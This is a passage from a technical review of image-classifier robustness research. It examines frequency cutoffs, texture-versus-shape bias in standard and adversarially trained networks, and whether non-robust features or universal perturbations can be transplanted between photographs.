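If the high frequencies were the whole non-robust component, a network that never learned them should withstand attacks after ordinary training, but if non-robust features occur at all frequencies, it should remain vulnerable. Almost every attack on Huang and colleagues' low-pass networks succeeded, while the adversarially trained network kept 51.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Yet the two kinds of network respond similarly to missing high frequencies, and Yin and colleagues' filtered network showed the same gains on noise and blur, and the same losses on fog, as their adversarially trained one. Yin and colleagues also describe as unsuccessful several proposed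 defences that use JPEG compression to discard fine detail before the network processes the image.

The attacks on the low-pass networks depended heavily on the low-frequency part of the perturbations. Because the test images were unfiltered, an attacker could in principle also have fooled these networks with high frequencies, which the networks had never learned to handle.

The cutoff is a more serious problem. A filter that keeps a quarter of the coefficients of a CIFAR-10 image leaves waves of up to about eight cycles per image, most of which are weak relative to the attack budget. A stricter filter might leave mainly robust features. But Bernhard and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on more heavily filtered images with the low-frequency penalty, and reached at most 11% accuracy under attack. The cutoff would have to fall to about two cycles, by the earlier estimate, to exclude the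 weak waves, and the "high-frequency component" would then include most of what makes the object recognisable.

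## Texture and shape cues in standard and adversarially trained networks

Li and Li compare their non-robust patches to animal textures. A frequency cutoff cannot isolate texture, because an animal's fur and its outline both contain low and high frequencies. Testing the role of texture therefore requires another way to separate it from shape, and the available methods sometimes give different results.

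### How researchers separate texture from shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, define texture as an image region with "spatially stationary statistics", meaning that the statistics are the same throughout. They define shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. By these definitions, a texture can contain small shapes. For example, a picture filled with bottles is a texture, even though each bottle has a shape.

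Style transfer puts this definition into practice. A trained network describes the texture of a picture by how strongly each pair of filters responds together, added up over all positions p:

G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) · F_j(p)

F_i(p) is the response of filter i at position p. The sum discards the positions, so moving a piece of texture hardly changes G. The procedure then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its G matches that of one picture and its filter responses at each position match those of another. The new image has the texture of the first picture and the layout of the second.

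Patch shuffling cuts an image into a grid and rearranges the pieces at random. Whatever the shuffle preserves counts as texture, and that depends on the grid size. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a 2 × 2 grid produces pieces 112 pixels wide, which may hold a whole face, while an 8 × 8 grid produces pieces 28 pixels wide.

In smoothing, texture is whatever the filter removes. A bilateral filter averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar brightness, so it flattens fine surface detail but preserves most strong edges.

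The table compares how the three procedures would treat parts of an animal photograph.

| Part of the picture | Style transfer | Shuffling pieces of 28 pixels | Bilateral filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine grain of the fur | Texture | Texture | Texture |
| Broad, high-contrast stripes | Texture | Mostly texture | Mostly shape, since the filter keeps them |
| An eye 20 pixels wide | Partly texture | Mostly texture, since it can fit in one piece | Mostly shape |
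| Outline of the whole animal | Shape | Shape | Shape |

Zhang and Zhu (2019) acknowledge in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* that no procedure can perfectly separate texture from shape and other information. A result about "texture" therefore applies only to the procedure that produced it.

### Coarse textures, fine contours and visible patterns

Texture can be coarse. For example, eight pairs of light and dark stripes across a 224-pixel photograph have a main frequency of 8 cycles per image, while the highest possible frequency is 112. A strong low-pass filter would blur the edges of the stripes but leave the stripes visible.

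Conversely, shape can have high-frequency content. A line drawing of a cat contains almost nothing except shape, but a line one pixel wide has equal strength at every frequency across its width, and most of those frequencies are high.

A texture can also be too strong for an attacker to reverse. Suppose a striped coat varies by 0.1 above and below its average brightness. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or 0.031, can reduce this variation to about 0.07 but cannot erase it. If the same pattern fills a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, its ℓ2 norm is about 39, well above the ℓ2 budget of 3 in one of the studies below.

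The attacker might still reverse the texture's class signal, since two animals' coats may differ only slightly in spacing or contrast. None of the three procedures measures that signal.

### The cue-conflict experiment

A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 such images by style transfer, from photographs of objects and textures in 16 everyday categories. They used only photographs that all four of their networks had classified correctly, so a network's failure to recognise one of the original cues cannot explain the results.

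People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. The instructions did not mention texture or shape and said that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks were trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the experimenters mapped the networks' 1,000 classes to the same 16 categories.

| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
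|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

Style transfer has some of the same circularity as Li and Li's test, because a trained standard network determines what counts as texture. The method usually takes its filters from the VGG family, which may be one reason VGG-16 gave the most texture answers. But people can also see the elephant skin in these images, so responding to the texture is not unique to networks.

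The same architecture can learn to prefer shape over texture if its training data changes. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, gave 81% shape answers. It was also more robust than the standard network to almost every kind of image distortion they tested.

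Blur was the exception, because the network that relied more on shape was more easily disturbed by the loss of high frequencies. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this is possibly because the paintings contain unusually strong high frequencies. Relying more on shape therefore does not necessarily mean relying less on fine detail.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that a forced choice between two cues shows which cue is more salient, but not which one a network depends on. A network might label a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant and still classify ordinary cats mainly by their outlines. The test also leaves out colour.

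They make three further objections to the images and the procedure. The transferred texture often carries colours and pieces of contour, so a "texture" answer may depend on those. The texture also covers the background as well as the object, which gives a network many more places to find it. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged shape answers.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. Shuffling a 3 × 3 grid removed global shape, shuffling a 6 × 6 grid removed local shape, a bilateral filter reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people saw the images for 200 milliseconds and chose a category from an alphabetical list that showed names instead of icons. They could also answer "not clear".

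The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals. The modern ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the standard one but a newer training recipe. CLIP is a vision transformer trained on images together with text.

| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
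| ResNet-50, modern | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, which in this experiment means structure that fits inside a piece about 75 pixels wide but not one about 37 pixels wide. Many noses, wheels and handles fit inside the larger piece. The gap between the two versions of ResNet-50 shows that training can greatly reduce this reliance.

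The comparison between shape and texture is less decisive than the figures of 28% and 80% suggest, because the alterations differed in strength. On Burgert and colleagues' scales, where an unaltered image scores 1, a nearly identical bilateral filter left a texture score of 0.52, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left a shape score of only 0.18. A stronger texture filter might have lowered accuracy further. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network separately from the loss of shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both incomplete removal and such artefacts.

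The texture score combines local variation in brightness with the share of power at high frequencies, and the study defines texture to include "high-frequency local variations". The experiment therefore mainly tests reliance on fine texture. Broad stripes are also texture by the definition of Geirhos and colleagues, but they can pass through the filter and help a network.

The choice of images may also have biased the results towards shape. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, and grouped the answers into 16 broad categories. When they tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, reducing texture left an average of 62% of the original accuracy instead of 80%. Texture evidently matters more when a network must separate similar classes. Even so, removing local shape left only 24% of the original accuracy, and 88% of the classes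 depended more on local shape than on texture.

Burgert and colleagues did not overturn the finding that standard networks choose texture far more often than people do when texture and shape conflict, though their objections make the size of that gap uncertain. It does not follow from this finding that networks depend mainly on texture in ordinary photographs, or that convolution makes such dependence unavoidable. Geirhos and colleagues' own training experiment had already provided evidence against the second idea.

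Reliance on texture also varies with the type of image. Burgert and colleagues found that, with the same architecture, networks for satellite and aerial images lost much of their accuracy when the filter reduced texture, while networks for medical images depended more on colour. A search for non-robust texture could therefore give different results for everyday photographs and aerial images.

### Shape answers after adversarial training

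Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, repeated the cue-conflict test with adversarially trained networks. They trained three architectures with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and compared each with a standard version. They also tested the networks on scrambled photographs, which lose much of the objects' shape, and on black silhouettes, which have no texture. For these two tests they used only photographs that both versions had classified correctly before alteration.

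| Network | Training | Shape answers on cue-conflict images | Accuracy on scrambled images | Accuracy on silhouettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Standard | 26.4% | 34.6% | 7.7% |
| AlexNet | Adversarial | 65.3% | 16.9% | 9.3% |
| GoogLeNet | Standard | 25.1% | 49.7% | 10.2% |
| GoogLeNet | Adversarial | 65.6% | 31.2% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 22.2% | 58.0% | 4.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 70.4% | 34.5% | 22.3% |

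Adversarial training reversed the preference in all three architectures, and the results on scrambled images support this. The reversal was incomplete, though, because the adversarially trained ResNet-50 still classified about a third of the scrambled photographs correctly. It could therefore use much information that does not depend on how the object's parts are arranged overall.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The shape percentages include only images to which a network gave one of the two expected answers, between 669 and 877 out of 1,200. The standard AlexNet also gave 26.4% shape answers here, compared with 42.9% in the original experiment on nearly the same images. The score evidently depends on which trained copy of a network researchers use, or on how they group its 1,000 classes into 16.

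Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, extended the test to ℓ∞ budgets and to transformers. Their cue-conflict score divides the number of shape answers by the number of all images, including images where the answer matches neither cue, so it is lower than the percentages above. The table compares standard networks with networks adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The edge images are thin line drawings, and XCiT-S12 is a transformer.

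| Network | Training | Cue-conflict | Silhouettes | Edge images | Low-pass images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 19.6% | 41.9% | 18.1% | 37.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 42.3% | 56.9% | 26.9% | 35.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 17.4% | 48.1% | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 43.1% | 58.8% | 25.6% | 38.5% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Standard | 18.3% | 56.9% | 28.8% | 40.6% |
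| Wide ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 44.9% | 63.8% | 30.6% | 38.1% |
| XCiT-S12 | Standard | 25.6% | 61.9% | 37.5% | 46.7% |
| XCiT-S12 | Adversarial | 46.8% | 63.8% | 31.9% | 39.8% |

The cue-conflict score rose by more than 20 points in every architecture, and ℓ2 training had a similar effect. For the convolutional networks, the score increased steadily with the training budget, but they still gave the shape answer on fewer than half of the images, well below the human score of 77.6%.

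### Small budgets and shape without robustness

This change may make the networks robust or merely accompany robustness. In 2019, Zhang and Zhu tested networks on style-transferred versions of Tiny ImageNet and Caltech-256, which has photographs in 257 categories. Because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, they included a control network and stopped its standard training early so that its accuracy would be similarly low.

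The stylized columns below include only images that the network classified correctly in their original form. The budgets are presumably in steps of 1/255. FGSM is adversarial training with a single gradient step instead of several.

| Training | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, stylized | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, stylized | Tiny ImageNet, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.32% | 16.83% | 72.02% | 7.25% | 0.01% |
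| Standard, undertrained | 69.04% | 9.75% | 60.35% | 7.16% | 0.01% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 1 | 79.11% | 22.07% | 69.42% | 18.31% | 0.18% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 4 | 72.22% | 21.10% | 61.85% | 20.51% | 6.87% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 8 | 66.41% | 19.75% | 54.42% | 18.81% | 14.25% |
| FGSM, budget of 8 | 70.88% | 21.23% | 66.21% | 15.07% | 0.01% |

The undertrained networks did no better than the standard ones on stylized images, so low clean accuracy does not explain the gain from adversarial training. But the gain depends little on the degree of robustness. Training with the smallest perturbation budget produced almost all of the gain but left the Tiny ImageNet network with almost no adversarial robustness. FGSM training doubled the accuracy on stylized Tiny ImageNet images but gave no measurable robustness to the multi-step attack.

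One possible reason is that style transfer leaves faint patterns in an image that interfere with a standard network's predictions. Training against even tiny perturbations could teach a network to ignore these patterns, which would help it recognise the shape without reducing its use of visible texture. Zhang and Zhu did not test this.

They also used a transformation called saturation, which pushes every pixel towards black or white. A pixel with value v becomes

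sign(2v − 1) · |2v − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2

where p is the saturation level and p = 2 leaves the image unchanged. At p = 8, neighbouring values of 0.4 and 0.6 become about 0.17 and 0.83. At p = 1,024, almost every pixel is fully black or white. This removes gradual surface variation and sharpens the contours. Adversarially trained networks lost much less accuracy than standard ones, and those with more robustness to attack lost the least.

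Zhang and Zhu take their results on saturated images as evidence that adversarially trained networks rely on shape, but saturation also increases contrast. In Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper's tests, ℓ∞ adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on low-contrast images from 84% to 29%. A network that ignores weak signals could do better on saturated images simply because the remaining signals are stronger. The same caution applies to Chen and colleagues' results on black-and-white photographs, where adversarial training raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 17.0% to 53.9% but GoogLeNet's only from 43.5% to 44.6%.

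### More neurons for texture and colour

Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training produces fewer neurons that respond to objects and their parts, whereas it should produce more if shape answers came from shape detectors. They used Network Dissection, which compares the image regions where a channel (the map of one filter's responses) is active with regions that people have labelled. It then gives the channel the label of the concept whose regions overlap best with the channel's own.

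After adversarial training, GoogLeNet had 102% more colour channels and 34% more texture channels, but 20% fewer object channels and 26% fewer part channels. AlexNet had 117% more colour channels, 7% more texture channels and 28% fewer object channels. Across the three architectures, between 10% and 15% of the channels moved to the simpler colour and texture categories. Among its object channels, AlexNet had fewer for dogs, cats and people and more for sky and ceilings.

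Individual channels also became more selective. In AlexNet, a channel responded to an average of 22.4 concepts after adversarial training, down from 26.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that this leaves an attacker fewer inputs that can wrongly activate a channel.

Researchers switched off the networks' channels one at a time and counted how many correct shape and texture answers changed. Switching off a texture channel in the standard AlexNet changed almost twice as many texture answers as shape answers, while in the adversarially trained version it changed about as many of one as the other. One channel of the standard network, labelled "spiralled", responded to wheels and clocks and helped to recognise some objects by shape and others by texture.

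A network can therefore use texture-like parts to recognise a shape, much as a few curved strokes can form a wheel. This finding rules out a simple version of the theory, in which adversarial training deletes texture detectors and keeps shape detectors. It does not show that the additional channels carry robust texture, because Network Dissection labels a channel by where it is active, not by how easily an attacker can change its activation.

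A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet without any attacks also had more colour and texture channels and fewer object channels than a standard one. Further training on ordinary photographs reversed this and brought the share of texture answers back to 79.7%. Changes in the training images can therefore produce the shift towards simple channels, as adversarial training does.

Chen and colleagues also measured the smoothness of the filters by their total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights. The average fell from 110.2 to 63.6 in AlexNet and from 36.5 to 22.8 in GoogLeNet, but it rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18.4 to 20.0. ResNet-50 also had the largest increase in shape answers, so that increase does not require smoother filters.

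### The proposed frequency explanation

Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper argue that texture is local and lies mostly at middle and high frequencies, where attacks can mislead a network by altering it slightly. They propose that adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to these frequencies, so it relies more on low ones, which are needed to represent an object's overall shape.

Silhouettes and edge images both show shape without texture, but the power of a silhouette is mostly at low frequencies, while thin lines have much of theirs at high ones. They therefore allow a partial test of whether adversarial training teaches networks to use shape in general. If it does, both kinds of image should become easier to recognise. In the table above, accuracy on silhouettes rose for all four architectures. Accuracy on edge images rose clearly only for ResNet-18, hardly changed for the two larger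 ResNets and fell for the transformer. The edge set contains only 160 images, so a change of two percentage points is about three images.

This pattern suggests that adversarially trained networks use coarse shape more than fine shape, as the frequency explanation predicts. The results on low-pass images fit that explanation less well. A network that relies more on low frequencies should recognise these images more easily, but accuracy fell slightly for the ResNets and by seven points for the transformer. Blurring also weakens contrast, which may have hidden a benefit.

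Two networks can also use frequencies differently and still prefer shape about equally often. Gavrikov and colleagues found that ℓ∞ training gave better results than ℓ2 training on high-frequency images and worse results on low-frequency ones. With ResNet-50, however, the two methods had similar cue-conflict scores, 43.1% and 44.0%. They describe their explanation as an intuition that does not cover every result. For example, adversarial training improved accuracy on stylized images for convolutional networks but reduced it for the transformer, from 57.8% to 48.8%.

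In a larger comparison of 48 ResNet-50 networks, Gavrikov and Keuper found a correlation of 0.66 between the share of shape answers and accuracy on low-pass images relative to clean accuracy. However, reliance on low frequencies does not guarantee reliance on shape, or the reverse. A network trained on Stylized-ImageNet gave 81% shape answers with a relative low-pass accuracy of 0.56, while the standard network gave only 21% shape answers but had a higher relative low-pass accuracy of 0.63.

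A preference for shape does not guarantee adversarial robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper found no significant correlation between shape preference and robustness among the networks without adversarial training. Among the adversarially trained networks, robustness was highest when shape and texture answers were about equally common. These networks differed only in the norm and budget of the training attack, so the attack budget, rather than shape preference, may explain this pattern.

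No single preference explained how well the 48 networks generalised. Networks that chose shape over texture more often were consistently less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which suggests that texture contains useful information. Subramanian and colleagues had linked shape preference to the width of the frequency band used for recognition, but the width of that band did not explain generalisation in the larger comparison of 48 networks either.

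### Texture as the patch model's non-robust component

One of the closest matches between texture and the patch model is that both are local. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that classify an image using only small pieces of it. With pieces of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet had a top-five accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. When they trained and tested it on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture no longer predicts the class, its top-five accuracy was only 10.0%.

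Small pieces of a photograph can therefore predict the label, and texture supplies much of that information. The information is plausibly spread across many pieces, since a texture repeats and a 224×224-pixel image has room for 576 separate pieces of this size. The accuracy figures do not prove this, because a BagNet might get most of its evidence from a few informative pieces.

Shape is harder to place in the patch model, which contains nothing that corresponds to the arrangement of parts. The patch network adds up its responses to all patches, so rearranging whole patches cannot change its answer, however it is trained. Real networks do depend on arrangement. The standard ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled image pieces 37 pixels wide, and adversarially trained networks depended even more on the arrangement in Chen and colleagues' scrambling test.

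The patch model's robust patches correspond better to local shape, such as a cat's ears. But Burgert and colleagues report that standard networks need local shape most, whereas standard networks in the patch model hardly learn the robust feature. Their result therefore conflicts with treating texture as the non-robust feature and local shape as the robust one.

Weakness relative to ε is the most doubtful property. Suppose that a texture varies by β above and below its average and fills each of 15 patches, while a robust pattern twice as strong fills one. These are the proportions of Li and Li's simulation. By the model's growth rule, the texture keeps its lead even under the full attack if

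15 · (β − ε)³ > (2β − ε)³

which holds when β is more than about 3.1 times ε. At a budget of 4/255, this means a variation of about 13 brightness steps in either direction, which a striped coat or rough bark can easily exceed. The model then predicts that adversarial training would not overturn the preference for such a texture. Yet networks trained at that budget gave shape answers more than twice as often in three of the four architectures above, and nearly twice as often in the fourth.

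This discrepancy may arise because an attack can remove a texture's class signal without hiding the texture. Chen and colleagues note that ImageNet contains about 150 four-legged species, whose coats may differ from one another by much less than the brightness varies within each coat. An attacker could then reverse the differences between species while leaving the coats visible, and adversarial training would make texture less useful to the network in general. Testing this would require measuring how much of a texture's class signal remains after a perturbation within the budget. Cue-conflict images cannot be used to measure this because they contain the texture at full strength.

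The evidence on attacks is also ambiguous. *Defective Convolutional Networks* (2019) cites earlier work in which adversarial perturbations usually made a patch of the image resemble the texture of a wrong class. That would match the swap in the patch model. But in the paper's example, an altered patch of panda skin looks like a monkey's face, which is as much a small shape as a texture.

Texture predicts the label, and adversarial training reduces networks' bias toward it. However, these experiments tested networks only after training, so they do not show whether networks learn texture before shape. Style transfer can move a texture from one image to another, and standard networks usually classify the resulting image by that texture. But it recomputes the whole image and changes it far more than the usual perturbation budgets allow, whereas the patch model requires a fixed, weak component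 that an attacker can subtract from one image and add to another.

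## Whether non-robust components can be separated and moved between images

In the patch model, Li and Li's attack replaces one class's non-robust vector with another's. It works on almost every image because the network responds to these vectors the same way whatever else the image shows. If photographs had this structure, an experimenter could move the non-robust part of one photograph into a second, and a standard network would assign the second photograph the class of the first. The second photograph's robust feature should hardly interfere, because the network in the model barely learns it.

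### Grafting high frequencies onto other photographs

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, tried to move non-robust components between images. They first ran two ResNet-50 networks, one with standard training and one with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 1, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

| | Robust network correct | Robust network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network correct | 33,071 | 5,002 |
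| Standard network wrong | 2,140 | 9,787 |

They argue that non-robust features explain the 5,002 images that only the standard network classifies correctly. In the 2,140 images that only the robust network classifies correctly, they argue, non-robust features point to a wrong class and mislead the standard network. They call these features natural jammers. The patch model has no such images, because every non-robust patch holds the vector of the image's own class. To include them, the model would have to let some images hold a wrong class's vector, and that vector should then mislead the network in other images too.

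Zhang, Zhang and colleagues then applied circular low-pass filters and tested the standard network again, keeping the images in their original groups. At a radius of 50, which keeps about 16% of the coefficients, its accuracy on the robust-only images rose from 0% to 31.8%. At a radius of 30, which keeps about 6%, its accuracy on the standard-only images fell from 100% to 23.7%. Enlarging the centre of each picture also raised accuracy on the robust-only images and lowered it on the standard-only ones. They conclude that jammers work only when high frequencies line up with particular spatial structures, which they call spectral-spatial locking.

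The graft tests this idea. It combines the low frequencies of an image x_c that both networks classify correctly with the high frequencies of a robust-only image x_j:

x_hybrid = F⁻¹( M ⊙ F(x_c) + (1 − M) ⊙ F(x_j) )

F is the Fourier transform, and the mask M keeps the frequencies within a radius of 50. The standard network gave the hybrid the wrong label it had given x_j in only 0.17% of random pairs. When the researchers rebuilt a robust-only image from its own two parts, the network made the same mistake as before in 99.9% of cases.

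### Selection effects and a demanding test

The filtering result follows partly from how the researchers chose the images. The standard network's accuracy starts at 0% on the robust-only images and 100% on the standard-only ones, so any alteration that changes some of the network's answers will raise the first figure and lower the second, whatever it removes from the picture.

Very small alterations to an image can change which group it falls in. Trimming 2% of the picture's edge moved 738 of the 2,140 images out of the robust-only group, because one network or the other changed its prediction, and brought 873 new ones in. Many of these images are probably borderline, since the standard network's average confidence was 52% in its wrong predictions on the robust-only images, compared with 66% in its correct predictions on the standard-only images.

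The two filtering figures also come from different radii, so they are not directly comparable. The filter does not help overall. At a radius of 50, it corrected the classification of about 680 robust-only images but caused errors on about 4,900 images that both networks had classified correctly. A useful control would apply the same filter to images that only one of two standard networks classifies correctly. If accuracy recovered by a similar amount on those images, the result would have little to do with robustness.

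The graft avoids this selection problem, but it is a demanding test because the grafted high frequencies must outweigh the host's low frequencies. The standard network still classified 85.1% of the host images correctly after the filter had removed their high frequencies, so their low frequencies already favoured the right class. Suppose that in a photograph of a husky, the low frequencies put "husky" ahead of "wolf" by 0.3 and the high frequencies add 0.5 to "wolf". The network classifies the photograph as "wolf", and a low-pass filter restores the right label. Grafted onto a teapot, the same high frequencies add 0.5 to "wolf", but if "teapot" leads by 10, the label stays the same even though the component is perfectly additive. Measuring how far the score for "wolf" rises in the new host would test additivity more directly.

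With 1,000 classes, about 0.1% of random hosts would already belong to the jammer's wrong class, so much of the 0.17% may be coincidence unless the researchers excluded such pairs. Adding an image's two parts back together returns the original apart from rounding, so the 99.9% figure is not evidence of locking either. The standard-only images would also have been better donors for testing the patch model, because their non-robust features supposedly carry the correct label.

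Even so, the graft is evidence against a version of the patch model in which jammers are fixed high-frequency vectors that determine the prediction for any image they are placed in. High frequencies may still add a smaller, fixed amount to the scores.

Which images count as jammed also depends heavily on the network. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared the robust-only groups of different architectures by dividing the number of images in both groups by the number in at least one, and the result was typically below 0.15. For two groups of equal size, 0.15 means that each shares about 26% of its images with the other, while random groups of this size would share about 4%. So the photographs matter, but most of the group changes with the network. Retraining the same architecture from a new random start might also move many borderline images in or out of the group, so this comparison does not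 isolate the effect of architecture.

### Hybrids with a lower cutoff

An earlier experiment with the same kind of hybrid gave a very different result. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, combined the low frequencies of one ImageNet photograph with the high frequencies of another and tested a standard VGG-19 network on the hybrids. The table converts the width of their square filter into cycles per image.

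| Cutoff (cycles per image) | Accuracy on high frequencies alone | Hybrids given the class of the high-frequency photograph | Hybrids given the class of the low-frequency photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53.31% | 34.31% | 0.21% |
| 8 | 41.79% | 26.54% | 0.32% |
| 10 | 31.07% | 20.39% | 0.52% |
| 12 | 23.13% | 15.95% | 0.87% |

At every cutoff, the network recognised the photograph that supplied the hybrid's high frequencies about two-thirds as often as it did from those frequencies alone. Much of the class information in these frequencies therefore keeps its effect when they are moved to an unrelated image, roughly as an additive model predicts.

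But the transplanted part is strong. Frequencies above 6 cycles include most of what makes an object recognisable, and with a 1/f² spectrum they hold about 60% of a 224-pixel image's power. The success rate halves as the cutoff rises from 6 to 12 cycles. The *Natural Jammers* graft moved only frequencies above 50 cycles, so its near-zero result may be due as much to the cutoff as to any locking.

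Even the part above 50 cycles is large compared with an adversarial perturbation. In a greyscale photograph with the brightness variation assumed earlier, its ℓ2 length would be about 23 with a spectral exponent of 2 and about 10 with an exponent of 2.7. The robust network was trained against perturbations with an ℓ2 length of at most 1.

### Perturbations that work on most images

In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a network when added to most images. It is the nearest real counterpart to the patch-model attack, because the attacker does not need to adapt it to the host image.

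To make a single pattern that changes a network's answers on many images, Zhang, Benz and colleagues start with an all-zero pattern and compute how it should change to raise the average loss over a random batch of images. They adjust the pattern, clip it to an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255 and repeat with new batches. The resulting patterns changed the answers of five ImageNet networks on 86% to 94% of validation images. Patterns designed to make the networks answer "red panda" succeeded in 69% to 82% of cases.

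These patterns rely heavily on high frequencies. On VGG-19, a pattern without frequencies below about 30 cycles per image still fooled the network 90.1% of the time, compared with 94.4% for an unrestricted one. Low-pass filtering the pattern or penalising it for roughness reduced its success considerably. Zhang, Benz and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations that fool networks on most images are strictly a high-frequency phenomenon. However, all five networks are convolutional, and small filters may favour high-frequency attacks.

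Some high-frequency patterns can therefore work in almost any host image, so locking is not a general property of high frequencies. But an attacker optimised these patterns to work across images, so their existence does not show that photographs naturally contain them.

In the earlier study *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), Zhang, Benz and colleagues examined whether a perturbation has an effect of its own. They fed VGG-19 the image a, the perturbation b and their sum a + b separately, and compared the 1,000 class scores for each. If the scores for b correlate strongly with those for a + b, the perturbation dominates the result. As a check, they added pairs of ordinary photographs together. When the network gave the sum the class of one of the two photographs, that photograph's scores correlated more strongly with the sum's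 scores 96% of the time.

For a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion", the network's scores for the perturbed image followed its scores for the perturbation alone and were almost unrelated to those for the original image. For image-specific perturbations, the scores for the perturbation alone were only weakly related to those for the perturbed image, although the perturbed image still fooled the network. The researchers conclude that image-specific perturbations form features only in combination with the image they were made for. The main demonstration uses one image, but in a 2021 study they found the same contrast in the network's internal layers, averaged over 100 images.

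A network may fail to respond to a perturbation shown alone because it is very faint and unlike anything in the training data. But the universal patterns were also faint, and the network responded to them.

The host image still has some influence on how well a universal perturbation works. On VGG-19, the "red panda" pattern succeeded on all images of the most vulnerable classes but only about 40% of those in the most resistant classes, such as peacocks, which have fine repeated patterns. Zhang, Benz and colleagues attribute this to the classes' own high-frequency content, citing cosine similarities of 0.68 to 0.77 between rankings of the 1,000 classes. However, two unrelated rankings from 1 to 1,000 have an average cosine similarity of 0.75 unless the ranks are centred first, so these figures may not show any relation.

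### Patterns that move carry less class information

In the patch model, the vector that an attacker can insert into any image also predicts the label on clean images. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) found that in photographs, the perturbations that can be inserted into any image mostly lack the features that predict the label on clean images.

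The researchers used a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes and an ℓ2 budget of 6. When magnified, their universal perturbations contained recognisable birds, cat and dog heads, and outlines of cars. The parts of a perturbation that most often produced the target class on their own also looked most like that class. Universal perturbations kept some of their effect when shifted across the image. The success rate of image-specific perturbations fell to the 10% expected from guessing after a shift of more than eight pixels. In the patch model, a wrong class's vector would keep its full effect after moving to another patch.

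Park and colleagues then repeated the relabelled-image experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with both kinds of perturbation. A new network trained on image-specific perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy on the original test images, while one trained on universal perturbations reached 23.2%. Universal perturbations were also less likely to fool other networks. Park and colleagues also varied the number of images used to optimise each perturbation.

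| Images per perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the new network | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

The more images a perturbation has to work on, the less a new network learns from it about real photographs. One possible reason is that when many images share a perturbation, the network sees fewer distinct examples and can memorise them instead of learning anything general. This lack of variety would not explain the result under the patch model, in which one fixed vector per class is enough to classify nearly all clean images.

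### Weak patterns inside strong ones

Non-robust features may be hard to move because they are parts of robust ones. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) distinguish non-robust features that respond to separate artefacts of a dataset from "entangled" ones, which respond to small parts of a larger, robust pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose.

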